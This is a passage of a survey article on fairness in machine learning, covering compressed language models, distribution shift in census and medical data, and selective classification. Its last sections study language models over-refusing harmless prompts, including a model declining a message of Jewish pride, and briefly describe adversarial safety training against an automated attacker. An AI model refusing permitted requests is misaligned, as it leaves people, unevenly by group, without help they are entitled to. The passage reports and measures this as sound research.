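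Part of the disparity on new CIFAR-100 images may also be noise, since each class has only 100 test images. If pruning changed whether the network was right on a fifth of the images, in a random direction each time, the worst of the 100 classes would appear to lose about 11 points more than average by chance alone, and no training method could remove that gap.

### Answers that flip in language models

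Studies of compressed language models mostly measure what the models write about groups, not how accurately they serve those groups. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) took ten models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights and rounded the weights of each in five ways, once to 8 bits and four times to 4 bits. They compared the answers of the 50 rounded models with those of the originals on 13 datasets. In one dataset, BBQ, a question asks which of two people did something, but the text doesn't reveal it, so the unbiased answer is that nobody can tell.

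Up to 21% of answers flipped between biased and unbiased in a set of conversations, and up to 13% to 14% flipped in BBQ and a test of word associations. These flips occurred even where the average bias score didn't change significantly. The models always gave their most likely answer, so random sampling can't explain the flips. The 21% figure may be too high, because the researchers used another language model to judge the conversations, and it overcounted changes on some datasets. The lower figures come from multiple-choice questions, which needed no judge.

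A model's uncertainty predicted flips well. When a model spread its probability widely over the possible answers, 10% to 20% of its answers flipped, compared with fewer than 2% of confident answers on most datasets. These uncertain answers resemble the people near the decision boundary in Tran and colleagues' theorem. When Hua and colleagues trained a model to be less certain before rounding its parameters, more of its answers flipped. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

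In the rounded versions of Qwen 2.5 14B, biased answers about short people fell by 10.3%, while those about men rose by 7%. Averaged over all ten models, the changes were only −1.1% and +1.6%. This resembles the example with groups A and B, where large changes in opposite directions left the average almost the same.

In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (August 2026), Wu, Semenova and colleagues found similar cancellation. They applied 11 rounding and pruning methods to three models with 8 to 9 billion weights. One test measured whether the models matched men and women with stereotypical occupations. With one 3-bit method, stereotyping rose by about 6 points for men and fell by about 4 for women, while the overall score hardly changed.

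Their most extreme results are much less certain. Removing 10% of one model's layers raised stereotyped answers about people with Down's syndrome by 37.5 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −17 to +74. The largest change measured among many small groups also tends to overstate the true change, for the same reason that measured worst-group accuracy is too low on average.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether compression mainly destroys knowledge that was rare in the training data, by asking models about well-known and obscure subjects. The original models were about 30 percentage points more accurate on well-known subjects. They remained more accurate on these after mild compression, but their accuracy fell by a larger proportion than it did on obscure subjects. For example, a fall from 50% to 40% is a proportional loss of 20%, while a fall from 20% to 18% is a loss of 10%.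 The effect was small for 4-bit rounding and much larger for some kinds of pruning, and a second dataset showed a less consistent pattern. The test concerned obscure facts rather than minority groups, but the result is evidence against a general rule that compression does the most damage to whatever is rare.

### How few bits are too few

In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) tested newer and larger models: Qwen3.6-27B at eight levels of precision, Gemma-4-31B at six, and Bonsai-27B, which its developer had trained from the Qwen model to work with 1-bit weights. In the main test, each model had to continue an article that opened with a stereotype. Two other language models judged whether the answer endorsed the stereotype or rebutted it. Challenging the stereotype, correcting it and declining to continue all counted as rebuttals.

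Ferrara also measured how many bits per weight each file actually used. Two versions labelled "3-bit" used 4.01 and 4.31, because such files store some parts of the network at higher precision. The table gives the changes from full precision, in percentage points, according to the main judge.

| Model and measured bits per weight | Change in rebuttals | Change in endorsements |
| --- | --- | --- |
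| Qwen and Gemma, 4.0 to 8.5 bits | −1.1 to +4.4 | −1.5 to +1.5 |
| Qwen, 2.79 bits | −24.8 | −0.1 |
| Qwen, 2.27 bits | −53.7 | +0.3 |
| Gemma, 2.22 bits | −27.6 | +16.9 |
| Bonsai, 1.13 bits | −28.4 | +20.4 |

In 26% and 53% of their answers, the two low-precision Qwen versions just repeated the opening they had been given. Gemma and Bonsai continued past the opening, and endorsements replaced many of their rebuttals. The second judge's ratings supported the result for Bonsai but showed Gemma's endorsements rising by only 5 points. Bonsai still refused almost all directly harmful requests, so a refusal test alone would not have detected its rise in endorsements.

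Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, found changes at higher precision. They gave three models 12,148 BBQ questions, five times each, and selected those on which the original model never chose the stereotyped answer. With their parameters rounded to 8 bits, the models chose the stereotyped answer at least once on fewer than 1% of these questions. The share was 2.2% to 5.6% at 4 bits and 6.0% to 21.1% at 3 bits, depending on the model. Over all questions, the models chose "unknown" 76% of the time at full precision and 63% at 3 bits.

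Conversely, some questions that had always received the stereotyped answer received it less often at 3 bits. But far more questions had started with unbiased answers, so the overall share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%. Changes in both directions can therefore make a mostly unbiased model more biased.

Rounding to 8 bits changed little in these studies, but their results at 4 bits differ. Ferrara found that rounding to as few as 4.0 bits did not change average rebuttals or endorsements enough to count as a failure. Rounding Qwen to between 8.5 and 5.2 bits changed whether it gave an endorsement on 9% to 13% of a second set of prompts, no more than repeated sampling would change. Hua and colleagues found significant changes in 9% to 13% of average bias scores at 4 bits, depending on the method, compared with 2% at 8 bits.

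The difference could come from the models, the rounding methods or the tasks. A multiple-choice answer can flip when two options are almost tied, while the overall position of an article may depend less on any one close choice. The bit labels also make comparison harder, because Ferrara tested nothing between 2.79 and 4.01 bits, and Rath and Maliakkal's "3-bit" models may well fall in that range.

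The direction of the change also differs between studies. Rath and Maliakkal found a net rise in stereotyping on BBQ, Wu and colleagues found mostly small decreases on the same dataset, and Hua and colleagues found rises and falls about equally often across their 13 datasets.

Engineers can also try to reduce bias while rounding a model's parameters. Proskurina and colleagues add a penalty to GPTQ for differences between the model's internal outputs on paired sentences, one stereotyped and one with the stereotype reversed. They report that their 4-bit models were less biased than the unrounded originals and kept at least 90% of the original accuracy on standard tests.

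### Training for stability under weight changes

A model can also be trained to withstand changes to its weights by minimizing the loss after the worst small change. For each update, the usual algorithm, sharpness-aware minimization, moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This favors flat solutions, where the loss rises slowly in every direction.

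The average loss can be flat even when the loss for a small group has a steep slope. In the example with groups A and B, the average loss has a slope of zero and a curvature of 1.3, although B's loss has a slope of 0.9.

### Treating a distribution shift as a weight change

Jiang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift*, argue that stability under weight changes can also protect against changes in the data. They start from the fact that changing the values in any dataset's records can turn its distribution into another. To imitate data from a bank's new region, for instance, one could lower some applicants' ages and incomes and change some outcomes from "repaid" to "defaulted".

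The next step replaces the moved records with a change in the model's weights. Suppose the new region raises the model's average loss by b. Near the trained weights, a weight change ν raises the average loss on the old data by approximately the gradient times ν. Setting this product equal to b gives one equation with an unknown for each weight. Unless the gradient is zero, the equation has a solution, which is a weight change that raises the loss on the old data by about as much as the new region does.

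The argument assumes a small shift, a smooth loss and a nonzero gradient. The last assumption is a problem because training pushes the average gradient toward zero, though Jiang and colleagues note that models that are not well trained satisfy it easily. If b is 0.05 and the gradient has length 1, a weight change of length 0.05 is enough. If the gradient has length 0.01, the change must have length 5. A change that large may be far outside the range that training protects against, and the approximation may no longer hold.

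The change in inputs and the equivalent change in weights also match only in average loss. The new region might cause errors mostly among young applicants, while the equivalent weight change might cause them mostly among people with large debts. Stability under weight changes therefore doesn't guarantee stable performance for a particular group, unless the training objective treats that group separately.

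Jiang and colleagues' method does this for demographic parity. They show that the parity gap on new data can't exceed the gap on the old data plus the changes in both groups' average predictions. If a bank's average predicted chance of repayment is 50% for men and 45% for women, and each average can move by up to 3 points, the gap on the new data is at most 11 points. For each group, their method looks for the small weight change that most raises the average prediction, and adds that rise to the training loss. It also penalizes the parity gap on the training data.

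They tested the method on US census records from the American Community Survey, predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 and comparing men with women. The table gives accuracy and the demographic-parity difference on the new data. Adversarial debiasing uses a second network to predict a person's sex from the model's output, and trains the model to make that prediction difficult. Despite its name, it doesn't train on altered inputs.

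| Training method | Trained on 2016, tested on 2018 | Trained on Michigan, tested on California |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 77.8%, 3.3 points | 75.6%, 5.2 points |
| Parity penalty only | 77.7%, 2.1 points | 75.5%, 2.9 points |
| Adversarial debiasing | 75.9%, 2.4 points | 73.4%, 1.0 points |
| Parity and stability penalties | 77.5%, 1.4 points | 74.6%, 1.4 points |

Comparing the parity penalty alone with the combined method gives the best estimate of what stability adds. The combined method narrowed the gap by another 0.7 points over time and 1.5 points between states, and lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in both cases. Adversarial debiasing left a slightly smaller gap in California, but the difference was within the variation between runs, and its accuracy was lower.

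On versions of the Adult census data with artificial shifts, the method had the smallest gap under weak shifts, but adversarial debiasing had a smaller one under the strongest shift. This fits the assumption that the shift is small. Under the weakest shift, the method reduced the gap from 15.1 to 0.4 points, while accuracy fell from 82.1% to 78.8%. Predicting a low income for everyone would be right about 75% of the time on this dataset, so the method lost nearly half of the standard model's advantage over that rule. The reported gaps don't show whether women received more positive predictions or men received fewer.

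### Flatness and minority accuracy

Jiang and colleagues state that a flat solution is sufficient for robustness, but their experiments don't compare a minority's accuracy in flatter and sharper solutions. Tran and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. A slower version of their remedy equalizes gradients and curvatures across groups, as other researchers have done for fairness under distribution shift. On three of four datasets, this version gave higher accuracy for the worst-off group or class than equalizing only the losses. On photographs of house numbers, accuracy for the worst digit was 78.4% instead of 71.3%, but average accuracy was also 6 points higher, so the gain wasn't specific to the weakest class. On faces grouped by gender, worst-group accuracy was slightly lower, at 83.0% instead of 84.5%. The evidence is indirect because two groups can have equal curvature in a solution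 that is sharp for both.

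## Tests on real changes of time and place

In Jiang and colleagues' tests on census data, a fairness penalty kept part of its effect over two years and from one state to another. Such corrections have done worse under bigger changes. One lost all its effect on census data collected about twenty years later. Another, tested on hospital records, widened the gap between age groups when researchers applied the model to different wards.

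### Twenty years of census data

Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Your Fairness?*, trained networks on the Adult census records, which date from before 1996, and tested them on census data from 2014 and 2015. They measured the equalized-odds gap between men and women, which is the difference in false-positive rates plus the difference in false-negative rates. The fairness methods included adversarial debiasing, which Jiang and colleagues also tested, and LAFTR, which is similar, but its second network predicts a person's sex from the model's internal features instead of its output.

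| Training method | Accuracy, before 1996 | Gap, before 1996 | Gap, 2014 | Gap, 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 86.1% | 15.5 | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| LAFTR | 86.0% | 12.0 | 14.0 | 14.8 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 85.2% | 5.9 | 8.3 | 10.2 |
| Curvature matching | 85.3% | 4.8 | 6.3 | 8.2 |

The standard model's gap hardly changed, so the new data did not make classifiers less fair in general. But LAFTR's advantage over standard training disappeared, and adversarial debiasing's fell from 9.5 points to 4.5. Elsewhere the paper gives adversarial debiasing's 2015 gap as 12.4, which would reduce its advantage to 2.3. Wang and colleagues conclude that both methods were almost as unfair as standard training in 2015, but this fits LAFTR better than adversarial debiasing. They report accuracy only for the old data, so it's unclear how accurate any of the models were on the new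 data.

### Matching curvatures

The last row of the table shows their own remedy. They suspected that fairness methods equalize the groups' losses on the training data but not how fast those losses rise when conditions change. In their experiments, the minority's loss often had much higher curvature than the majority's.

The method estimates the curvature for each record by comparing the loss gradient at two nearby points, which avoids computing second derivatives. It then adds a penalty to adversarial fairness training for any difference between the two groups' curvature distributions.

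Curvature matching had the smallest gap in both later years, but its gap also grew, from 4.8 to 8.2 points. In 2015 its gap was 2.0 points smaller than that of adversarial debiasing, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points over three runs. In a test on celebrity photographs, the researchers trained on young faces and tested on older ones. The gap between people labeled "chubby" and others rose from 31.5 to 33.3 points with curvature matching and from 31.0 to 35.9 with LAFTR.

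Training can satisfy the penalty by making the majority's loss less stable instead of making the minority's more stable, which would be a kind of levelling down. The paper reports gaps but not each group's error rates, so readers can't tell whether this happened. It also has no comparison with tree ensembles, which Gardner and colleagues found hard to beat on tables of personal data.

### From American clinics to Colombia

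In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model to recognize 26 common skin conditions, plus a category for all others, on 12,024 cases from a telemedicine service in two US states. They counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. Accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points on new American cases, but by up to 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

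They then tested which parts of the data had changed. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 instead of 40. Since older people tend to have different skin conditions, the researchers reweighted the cases to give both countries the same mix of ages and sexes. Three of the 27 categories still differed in frequency. The images still differed when the researchers also adjusted for the conditions. For example, among women over 65 with one common skin growth, the Colombian cases had a median of five photographs and the American cases three.

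Their other experiment used records from a Boston hospital to predict which intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days. They trained a model on 80% of 17,641 patients from general units, then applied it to 10,442 patients from cardiac units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both types of unit, but the model was relatively inaccurate for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units and relatively accurate for them in the cardiac units.

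Schrouff and colleagues adjusted the model's predictions to equalize true-positive and false-positive rates across age groups in the general units. The accuracy gap fell from 7 to 0.8 points in those units but rose to 11.4 points in the cardiac units. The reversed pattern may explain the rise, because a correction that helps a badly served group in one place can increase its advantage in another.

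### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, using combinations of four diagnoses, four ways of grouping patients by age, sex or race, six training methods, and various settings. They then tested the models on five other X-ray collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Their fairness gap is the difference between groups in how often a model misses disease.

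In Boston, standard models missed an enlarged heart at rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Two robust training methods could close this gap while ranking patients about as well overall. Group DRO trains for the worst-off group, and DANN removes information about the group from the model's internal features.

Fairness in Boston did not reliably predict fairness elsewhere. For each of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and grouping, Yang and colleagues compared the models' fairness gaps in Boston with their gaps on the other collections. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs when patients were grouped by age, but −0.50 for collapsed lungs when they were grouped by sex and race together. It was negative in five combinations, where models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and only weakly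 positive in three more.

The gap between groups can grow even when a model gets worse for all of them. One standard model, trained in California to identify X-rays with no sign of disease, wrongly cleared sick men and women at nearly equal rates there. In Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points.

If engineers have no data from the new hospital, choosing the model with the smallest fairness gap at the original hospital may therefore be a mistake. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, diagnosis and grouping, the models whose features contained the least information about patients' groups were fairer on average than those with the smallest gap in Boston. DANN had the smallest average gap of the six training methods.

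*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports that removing group information helps more under distribution shift when a model can easily tell the groups apart, and that the benefit varies with the cause of the bias. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) warns that removing this information can create new bias. In one of that paper's datasets, 30.9% of men's X-rays and 20.5% of women's show fluid in the lungs, so features that looked the same for both sexes would have to lose some of the information about the disease.

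### When disease rates and scanners both differ

A method that guarantees fairness under a distribution shift must assume something stays the same. Under label shift, where only disease rates change, each group's error rates stay the same, and so does the equalized-odds gap. If only the scanner changes, disease rates stay the same, and a clinic can use them to correct the model. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022) say in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* that most real shifts are compound, with several parts of the data changing at once.

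Suppose a model gives every scan a score and flags scores above 0. In both group A and group B, 10% of patients are sick. Sick patients' scores center on +1.5 and healthy patients' on −1.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The model misses 6.7% of the sick patients in each group and flags 15.3% of all patients.

At a second clinic, a different scanner lowers scores in group B by 1, and 30% of patients in that group are sick. Nothing differs for group A. The staff don't yet know who is sick, so they move the cut-off for group B until the model again flags 15.3% of that group. The table shows the results of this adjustment when disease rates, the scanner or both have changed.

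| Change in group B | Flagged at the old cut-off | New cut-off | Sick people missed: old cut-off, new cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scanner only | 7.5% | −1.00 | 31%, 6.7% |
| Disease rate only | 32.7% | +1.48 | 6.7%, 49% |
| Both | 21.2% | +0.48 | 31%, 49% |

The repair works perfectly if only the scanner has changed. If the share of people who are sick has changed too, the repair moves the cut-off in the wrong direction, and the model misses about half of the sick people in group B. If the staff instead assume that the scanner hasn't changed and use the 21.2% flagged to estimate how many people are sick, they get 17% when the true figure is 30%.

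Changes in equipment can have large effects in practice. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, describes a UK breast-screening programme that tried a commercial system. At the vendor's cut-off, the recall rate was 48.3%. Local calibration reduced it to 13.0%, but it roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the X-ray equipment.

A model can keep a fairness guarantee in a new place by using only inputs whose relationship to the groups and outcomes doesn't change between places. Schrouff and colleagues found that no recorded variable in their intensive-care data qualified. A model with that guarantee would therefore have to give every patient the same prediction, which would be fair but useless.

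### Ten years after training

Fairness can change over time even within the same hospitals. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) built models to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, based on the design of a risk calculator that American surgeons have used for over ten years. They trained the models on operations at veterans' hospitals in 2013 and tested them quarter by quarter on 1.57 million operations from 2014 to 2023.

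Women had fewer than 10% of the operations, but the original models were 9 to 12.5 points more accurate for them than for men. Women had fewer complications, and the models produced fewer false alarms for them. Among patients who got pneumonia, however, the share the model identified was 18 points lower for women than for men (confidence interval 1 to 34 points).

Over the ten years, the accuracy gap between the sexes widened in all three models. In the pneumonia model, accuracy fell for both Black and White patients, but faster for Black patients. Davis and colleagues also tested an automatic procedure that recalibrated a model when its predicted risks no longer matched the outcomes of patients overall. In the readmission model, it brought the accuracy gap between the sexes back to about its original size. In the death model it only slowed the gap's growth, and in the pneumonia model it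 did not close the gap between Black and White patients.

Without updates, the pneumonia model's predicted risks became less reliable for men, while their reliability for women stayed about the same, so the gap between the sexes narrowed. Updating the model helped men more than women, so the gap remained. An auditor who looked only at the gap would therefore have preferred the model without updates, even though its predictions for men were getting worse.

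There is less evidence on how systems in clinical use perform across patient groups. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* found no significant difference by age, race or breast density, but included only 202 patients. None of the studies in the mammography review had planned to compare ethnic groups. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, a review of 27 US studies, reports lower sensitivity or more missed disease for minority patients in some settings. The problem persists in newer, more general models. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, a leading chest X-ray model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients across five datasets, and its gaps were larger than radiologists'.

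### Auditing for the worst nearby population

Nobody can test a model on every population it may later be used on, so some researchers compute the worst fairness gap over all populations close to the observed data. Mandal, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data*, took a classifier whose demographic-parity difference on the COMPAS data was at most 2 points. They raised the difference to at least 20 points by giving some defendants more weight than others, although each feature's distribution looked almost the same as before. Because they searched for weights that would do this, the example shows that such a rise is possible but not that it is likely.

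Mandal and colleagues also proposed training a classifier to be fair under every possible weighting. Taken literally, this requirement rules out any fixed rule that approves some people and rejects others, because a weighting could put all of one group's weight on an approved person and all of the other's on a rejected one. The groups' approval rates would then differ by 100 percentage points. In their experiments, classifiers that were fair under more weightings were less accurate.

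*From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, September 2025) limits how far the data can move. It measures this with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance records must move to turn one population into another. A record's features can change, but its group and outcome cannot. The audit computes the largest gap over all populations within a chosen distance, called the radius.

The calculation is simplest if every record can move by up to the radius. Suppose a lender approves 50% of group A and 40% of group B, so the gap is 10 points. Suppose also that 4% of A are rejected but close enough to the boundary to cross it, and 6% of B are approved but also close enough to cross. In the worst case, all of these people cross, and the gap becomes 10 + 4 + 6 = 20 points.

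If the limit applies to the average movement instead, the algorithm first moves the records that widen the gap most per unit of movement. With 900 people in A and 100 in B, one changed decision alters the gap by 1 percentage point in B but only 0.11 in A. The result therefore depends heavily on a few members of B close to the boundary.

Such an audit can itself be too pessimistic. In the lender's worst case, everyone near the boundary in A moves up while everyone near it in B moves down, which few real changes would cause. A shortcut from Ehyaei and colleagues is even more pessimistic. It divides the share of all applicants who are near the boundary, on either side, by the smaller group's share of the population, then adds the existing gap. If 8% of A and 12% of B are near the boundary, that is 8.4% of all applicants. Dividing by 0.1 and adding the existing gap gives a limit of 94 points,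 while the exact worst case is 20.

The audit can also miss real changes, because it keeps the outcomes fixed. In the clinic example, when the disease rate in group B rises from 10% to 30%, the model flags 32.7% of B and still 15.3% of A. No radius includes this change in the disease rate, although it raises the demographic-parity difference from zero to 17 points.

Ehyaei and colleagues tested the audit on applications for home-equity loans. They trained 10,000 models on samples of 1,000 records each and compared the audit's worst-case gap with the gap on the full dataset. The worst-case gap was usually larger, as their theory predicts. This tests protection against sampling error, since the full dataset comes from the same source as the samples. Their theorems give the amount by which to enlarge the radius for a small sample, but an auditor still has to guess how much a future population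 will differ from the current one.

### Why a gap does not reveal its cause

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible model usually performs differently across groups whose data differ. Suppose a model correctly classifies 95% of clear scans and 60% of borderline ones in both groups. If 10% of group A's scans and 40% of group B's are borderline, its accuracy is 91.5% for A and 81% for B.

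Pfohl and colleagues suggest reweighting A's scans to match the mix in B, then comparing the groups again. Accuracy in A would then also be 81%, so the mix explains the gap. But the test can't show whether a better model might be right about 80% of borderline scans. A poor model that ignores group membership can pass it as easily as the best model.

They tried the method on US census data. When the task was to predict income, differences in people's recorded features explained much of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups. When the task was to predict who has public health insurance, these differences generally didn't explain much of the gaps, and adding race and ethnicity to the model improved predictions for nearly every group. This suggests that something related to race or ethnicity but missing from the other features affects who is insured, though the test doesn't identify what it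 is.

If the data leave out some patients or record their illnesses wrongly, the comparison can mislead. If a clinic overlooks disease in group B, its records will list some sick people as healthy, and a model that repeats those mistakes will look accurate for group B. No test on the same records can detect these errors without an assumption about how they arose.

The Colombian result has the same limitation. Schrouff and colleagues found changes in patients' ages, conditions and images, but their tests don't show how much of the 12.86-point gap came from each. The Colombian data lacked medical histories, so the researchers couldn't check whether those had changed too. To isolate the effect of the cameras, someone would have to photograph the same patients with both countries' equipment.

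## Who is refused when a model declines to answer

Some models decline too many harmless cases, either by handing them to a person or by refusing outright. When a classifier skips the cases it is unsure about, its average accuracy usually rises, but its accuracy on the group it already served worst may rise little or even fall. Language models refuse harmless prompts about some groups more often than harmless prompts about others. These differences between groups are usually smaller than the differences between models.

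### Classifiers that skip doubtful cases

In selective classification, a classifier answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers. A higher threshold lowers coverage and usually raises accuracy on the cases it still answers.

Suppose the lender goes back to model 1, the standard model that correctly judged 846 of 900 people in group A and 80 of 100 in group B. It now passes doubtful applications to a loan officer, with these invented results:

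| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy if the model answers everyone | 94% | 80% | 92.6% |
| Right answers above the threshold | 700 | 35 | 735 |
| Wrong answers above the threshold | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Coverage | 78.9% | 50% | 76% |
| Accuracy on the cases answered | 98.6% | 70% | 96.7% |

Average accuracy rises by 4 points, but accuracy in B falls by 10, and the gap between the groups doubles to 29 points. The threshold leaves 15 of the 20 mistakes in B, because the model assigned high confidence to most of them, but only 10 of the 54 in A.

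Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested standard models on five datasets. As the models answered a smaller share of inputs, their average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but accuracy in the worst group fell on the CelebA photographs. On the sentence pairs of MultiNLI, answering only half the inputs raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap between those two groups grew from 12 to 20 points. On the other three datasets, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

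One of those three consists of chest X-rays, which the model checks for fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead. It then misses patients who have fluid but no tube, who may still need a diagnosis.

Jones and colleagues compare real classifiers with a hypothetical one that keeps the same numbers of right and wrong answers but picks them at random, regardless of group. For the lender, this baseline would keep 79% of the right answers and 34% of the wrong ones in each group, making accuracy about 97% in A and 90% in B. The real classifiers did much worse than this baseline for the worst group.

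Their explanation uses the margin, which is the model's confidence, made negative if the answer is wrong. If a group's margins follow a bell curve, a higher confidence threshold for answering raises the model's accuracy on the group when it is right about more than half of the members, and lowers it when it is right about fewer than half. Suppose a group's margins average −0.25, with a standard deviation of 1. The model is right about 40% of the group when it answers for everyone, but about 32% of the members it answers for when it requires a confidence of at least 1.

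Matching the random yardstick is hard even when accuracy is above 50% in both groups. Jones and colleagues prove that a match requires the least accurate group to have enough borderline cases, since a threshold removes those first. The lender's error rates are 20% in B and 6% in A, so B would need at least 3.3 times as many borderline cases per person as A.

Group DRO largely solved the problem. Its models had similar accuracy in every group before they declined any cases. As coverage fell, the worst group's accuracy rose at about the same rate as under the random baseline, with small shortfalls on Waterbirds and the X-rays.

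### Who gets an answer

Accuracy on the answered cases leaves out everyone the model skipped. In the lender's example, half of group B has to wait for a loan officer, compared with about a fifth of group A. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that handing uncertain cases to people affects groups unequally, because models tend to be most uncertain about under-represented groups.

In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) measured differences between groups in how often three models answered. The models label an image by comparing it with written descriptions. The researchers set one confidence threshold for all groups, aiming for the models to answer on 80% of the images. They usually measured confidence as the difference between the scores of the two best-matching labels. On the Waterbirds dataset, the share of images answered was 13 to 22 percentage points lower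 for the least-answered group than overall. The difference between the scores depends on the background as well as the bird, so a waterbird on land is more likely to fall below the threshold than one on water.

When they used only the best label's score, the gap shrank to between 4 and 6 points, while the error rate on the answered images rose by about 2 points. The same change worked less well on NICO++, a set of photographs of 60 kinds of object in six settings. It barely affected the coverage gap for one model and narrowed it by 3 to 4 points for the other two. The error rate in the worst setting rose by 5 to 7 points for all three.

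Sahoo and colleagues also compared each score with a crude alternative, adding random noise to the confidence values. With enough noise, the model skips images at random, so every group gets the same coverage, but the threshold no longer filters out mistakes. A method that narrows the coverage gap is therefore useful only if it does better than noise. For one model on NICO++, some amount of noise did at least as well as the best label's score on both coverage and errors.

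### Safety training as worst-case training

A language model may also decline because a request looks harmful. Developers train models to refuse such requests, then look for versions that the model still answers and train on those too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes adversarial training against an automated attacker, meant to make the model more resistant to malicious instructions while preserving its ability to do legitimate tasks. The attacker's search corresponds to the inner maximum in adversarial training, and the update to the model to the outer minimum.

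Some of the tests also use a worst case. In one, a model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. A model with a 99% chance of resisting each attempt would pass a test of 100 independent attempts only 37% of the time.

Suppose a model gives every request a risk score and refuses those above a cut-off. The scores are normally distributed, averaging +2 for harmful requests and −2 for harmless ones, each with a standard deviation of 1. With a cut-off of 0, the model answers 2.3% of harmful requests and refuses 2.3% of harmless ones. If attackers can lower the scores of harmful requests by 1, the model answers 16% of them. Lowering the cut-off to −1 brings that share back to 2.3%, but the model then refuses 16% of harmless requests.

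The extra caution can increase refusals more for some groups than for others. Suppose harmless requests that mention a certain group score 1 point higher than other harmless requests, because that group often appears in abusive text in the training data. Moving the cut-off from 0 to −1 raises refusals of these requests from 16% to 50%, an increase of 34 percentage points, compared with 14 for other harmless requests.

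The comparison with adversarial training is imperfect. Attacks on images are limited in size and leave the correct label unchanged. Nobody has a similar limit that covers every rewording of a harmful request, and changing one word can make a request harmless. Developers can train on harmless requests that look risky, which may teach the model to distinguish them from harmful ones. The two clusters in the Gaussian proofs are fixed, but better training can move a language model's scores for harmful and harmless requests further apart and reduce both kinds of error.

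### Refusing more without complying less

The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model declines. The harmful-compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that it answers unsafely. A model that refuses everything has an over-refusal rate of 100% and a harmful-compliance rate of 0%.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both rates in 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on four English-language benchmarks. Two of the 21 models also judged whether each response was a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. The table gives four of the results on OR-Bench, a benchmark made up mostly of harmless prompts that look risky.

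| Model | Over-refusal rate | Harmful-compliance rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across the models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03, so a model that refused more harmless requests was no less likely to comply with harmful ones. The risk-score example suggests why. Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-7B could differ mainly in their cut-offs, and a difference in cut-offs moves the two rates in opposite directions. Qwen-2.5-7B seems to separate harmful from harmless requests better than the others, and Airavata worse. Differences of that kind move both rates in the same direction. Across many models, the two effects can cancel, leaving almost no correlation.

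The estimate is also imprecise because it is based on only 21 models. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.46 to +0.41. Leaving out one model, Airavata, changes the correlation in the published rates to about −0.4, so there may be a moderate trade-off among the other models, although Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures.

The two judges agreed closely on over-refusal (a correlation of 0.99) but much less on harmful compliance (0.36). On ToxiGen, a benchmark of statements about 13 groups, one judge put Llama-3.1-8B's harmful-compliance rate at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. Many disagreements were about answers that came with disclaimers or gave only indirect help.

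### Harmless prompts about Jewish and Latino people

ToxiGen contains about 250,000 machine-written statements, half labeled toxic and half harmless. Llama-3.1-8B declined 8.61% of the harmless prompts overall, but 16.32% of those about Jewish people and 11.52% of those about Latino people. The related Llama-3-8B refused to answer a message expressing the writer's pride in being Jewish.

A group with a larger share of toxic prompts than other groups will have a higher total refusal rate, even if the model treats all groups alike. Al Hasan and Biswas therefore recalculate each group's rate as if its prompts had the same toxic share as the whole benchmark. Suppose a model refuses 10% of the harmless prompts about a group and 50% of the toxic ones, and 60% of the group's prompts are toxic. Its refusal rate for the group is 34%. If 50% of the whole benchmark is toxic, the recalculated rate is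 30%, so the group's mix of prompts accounts for 4 percentage points.

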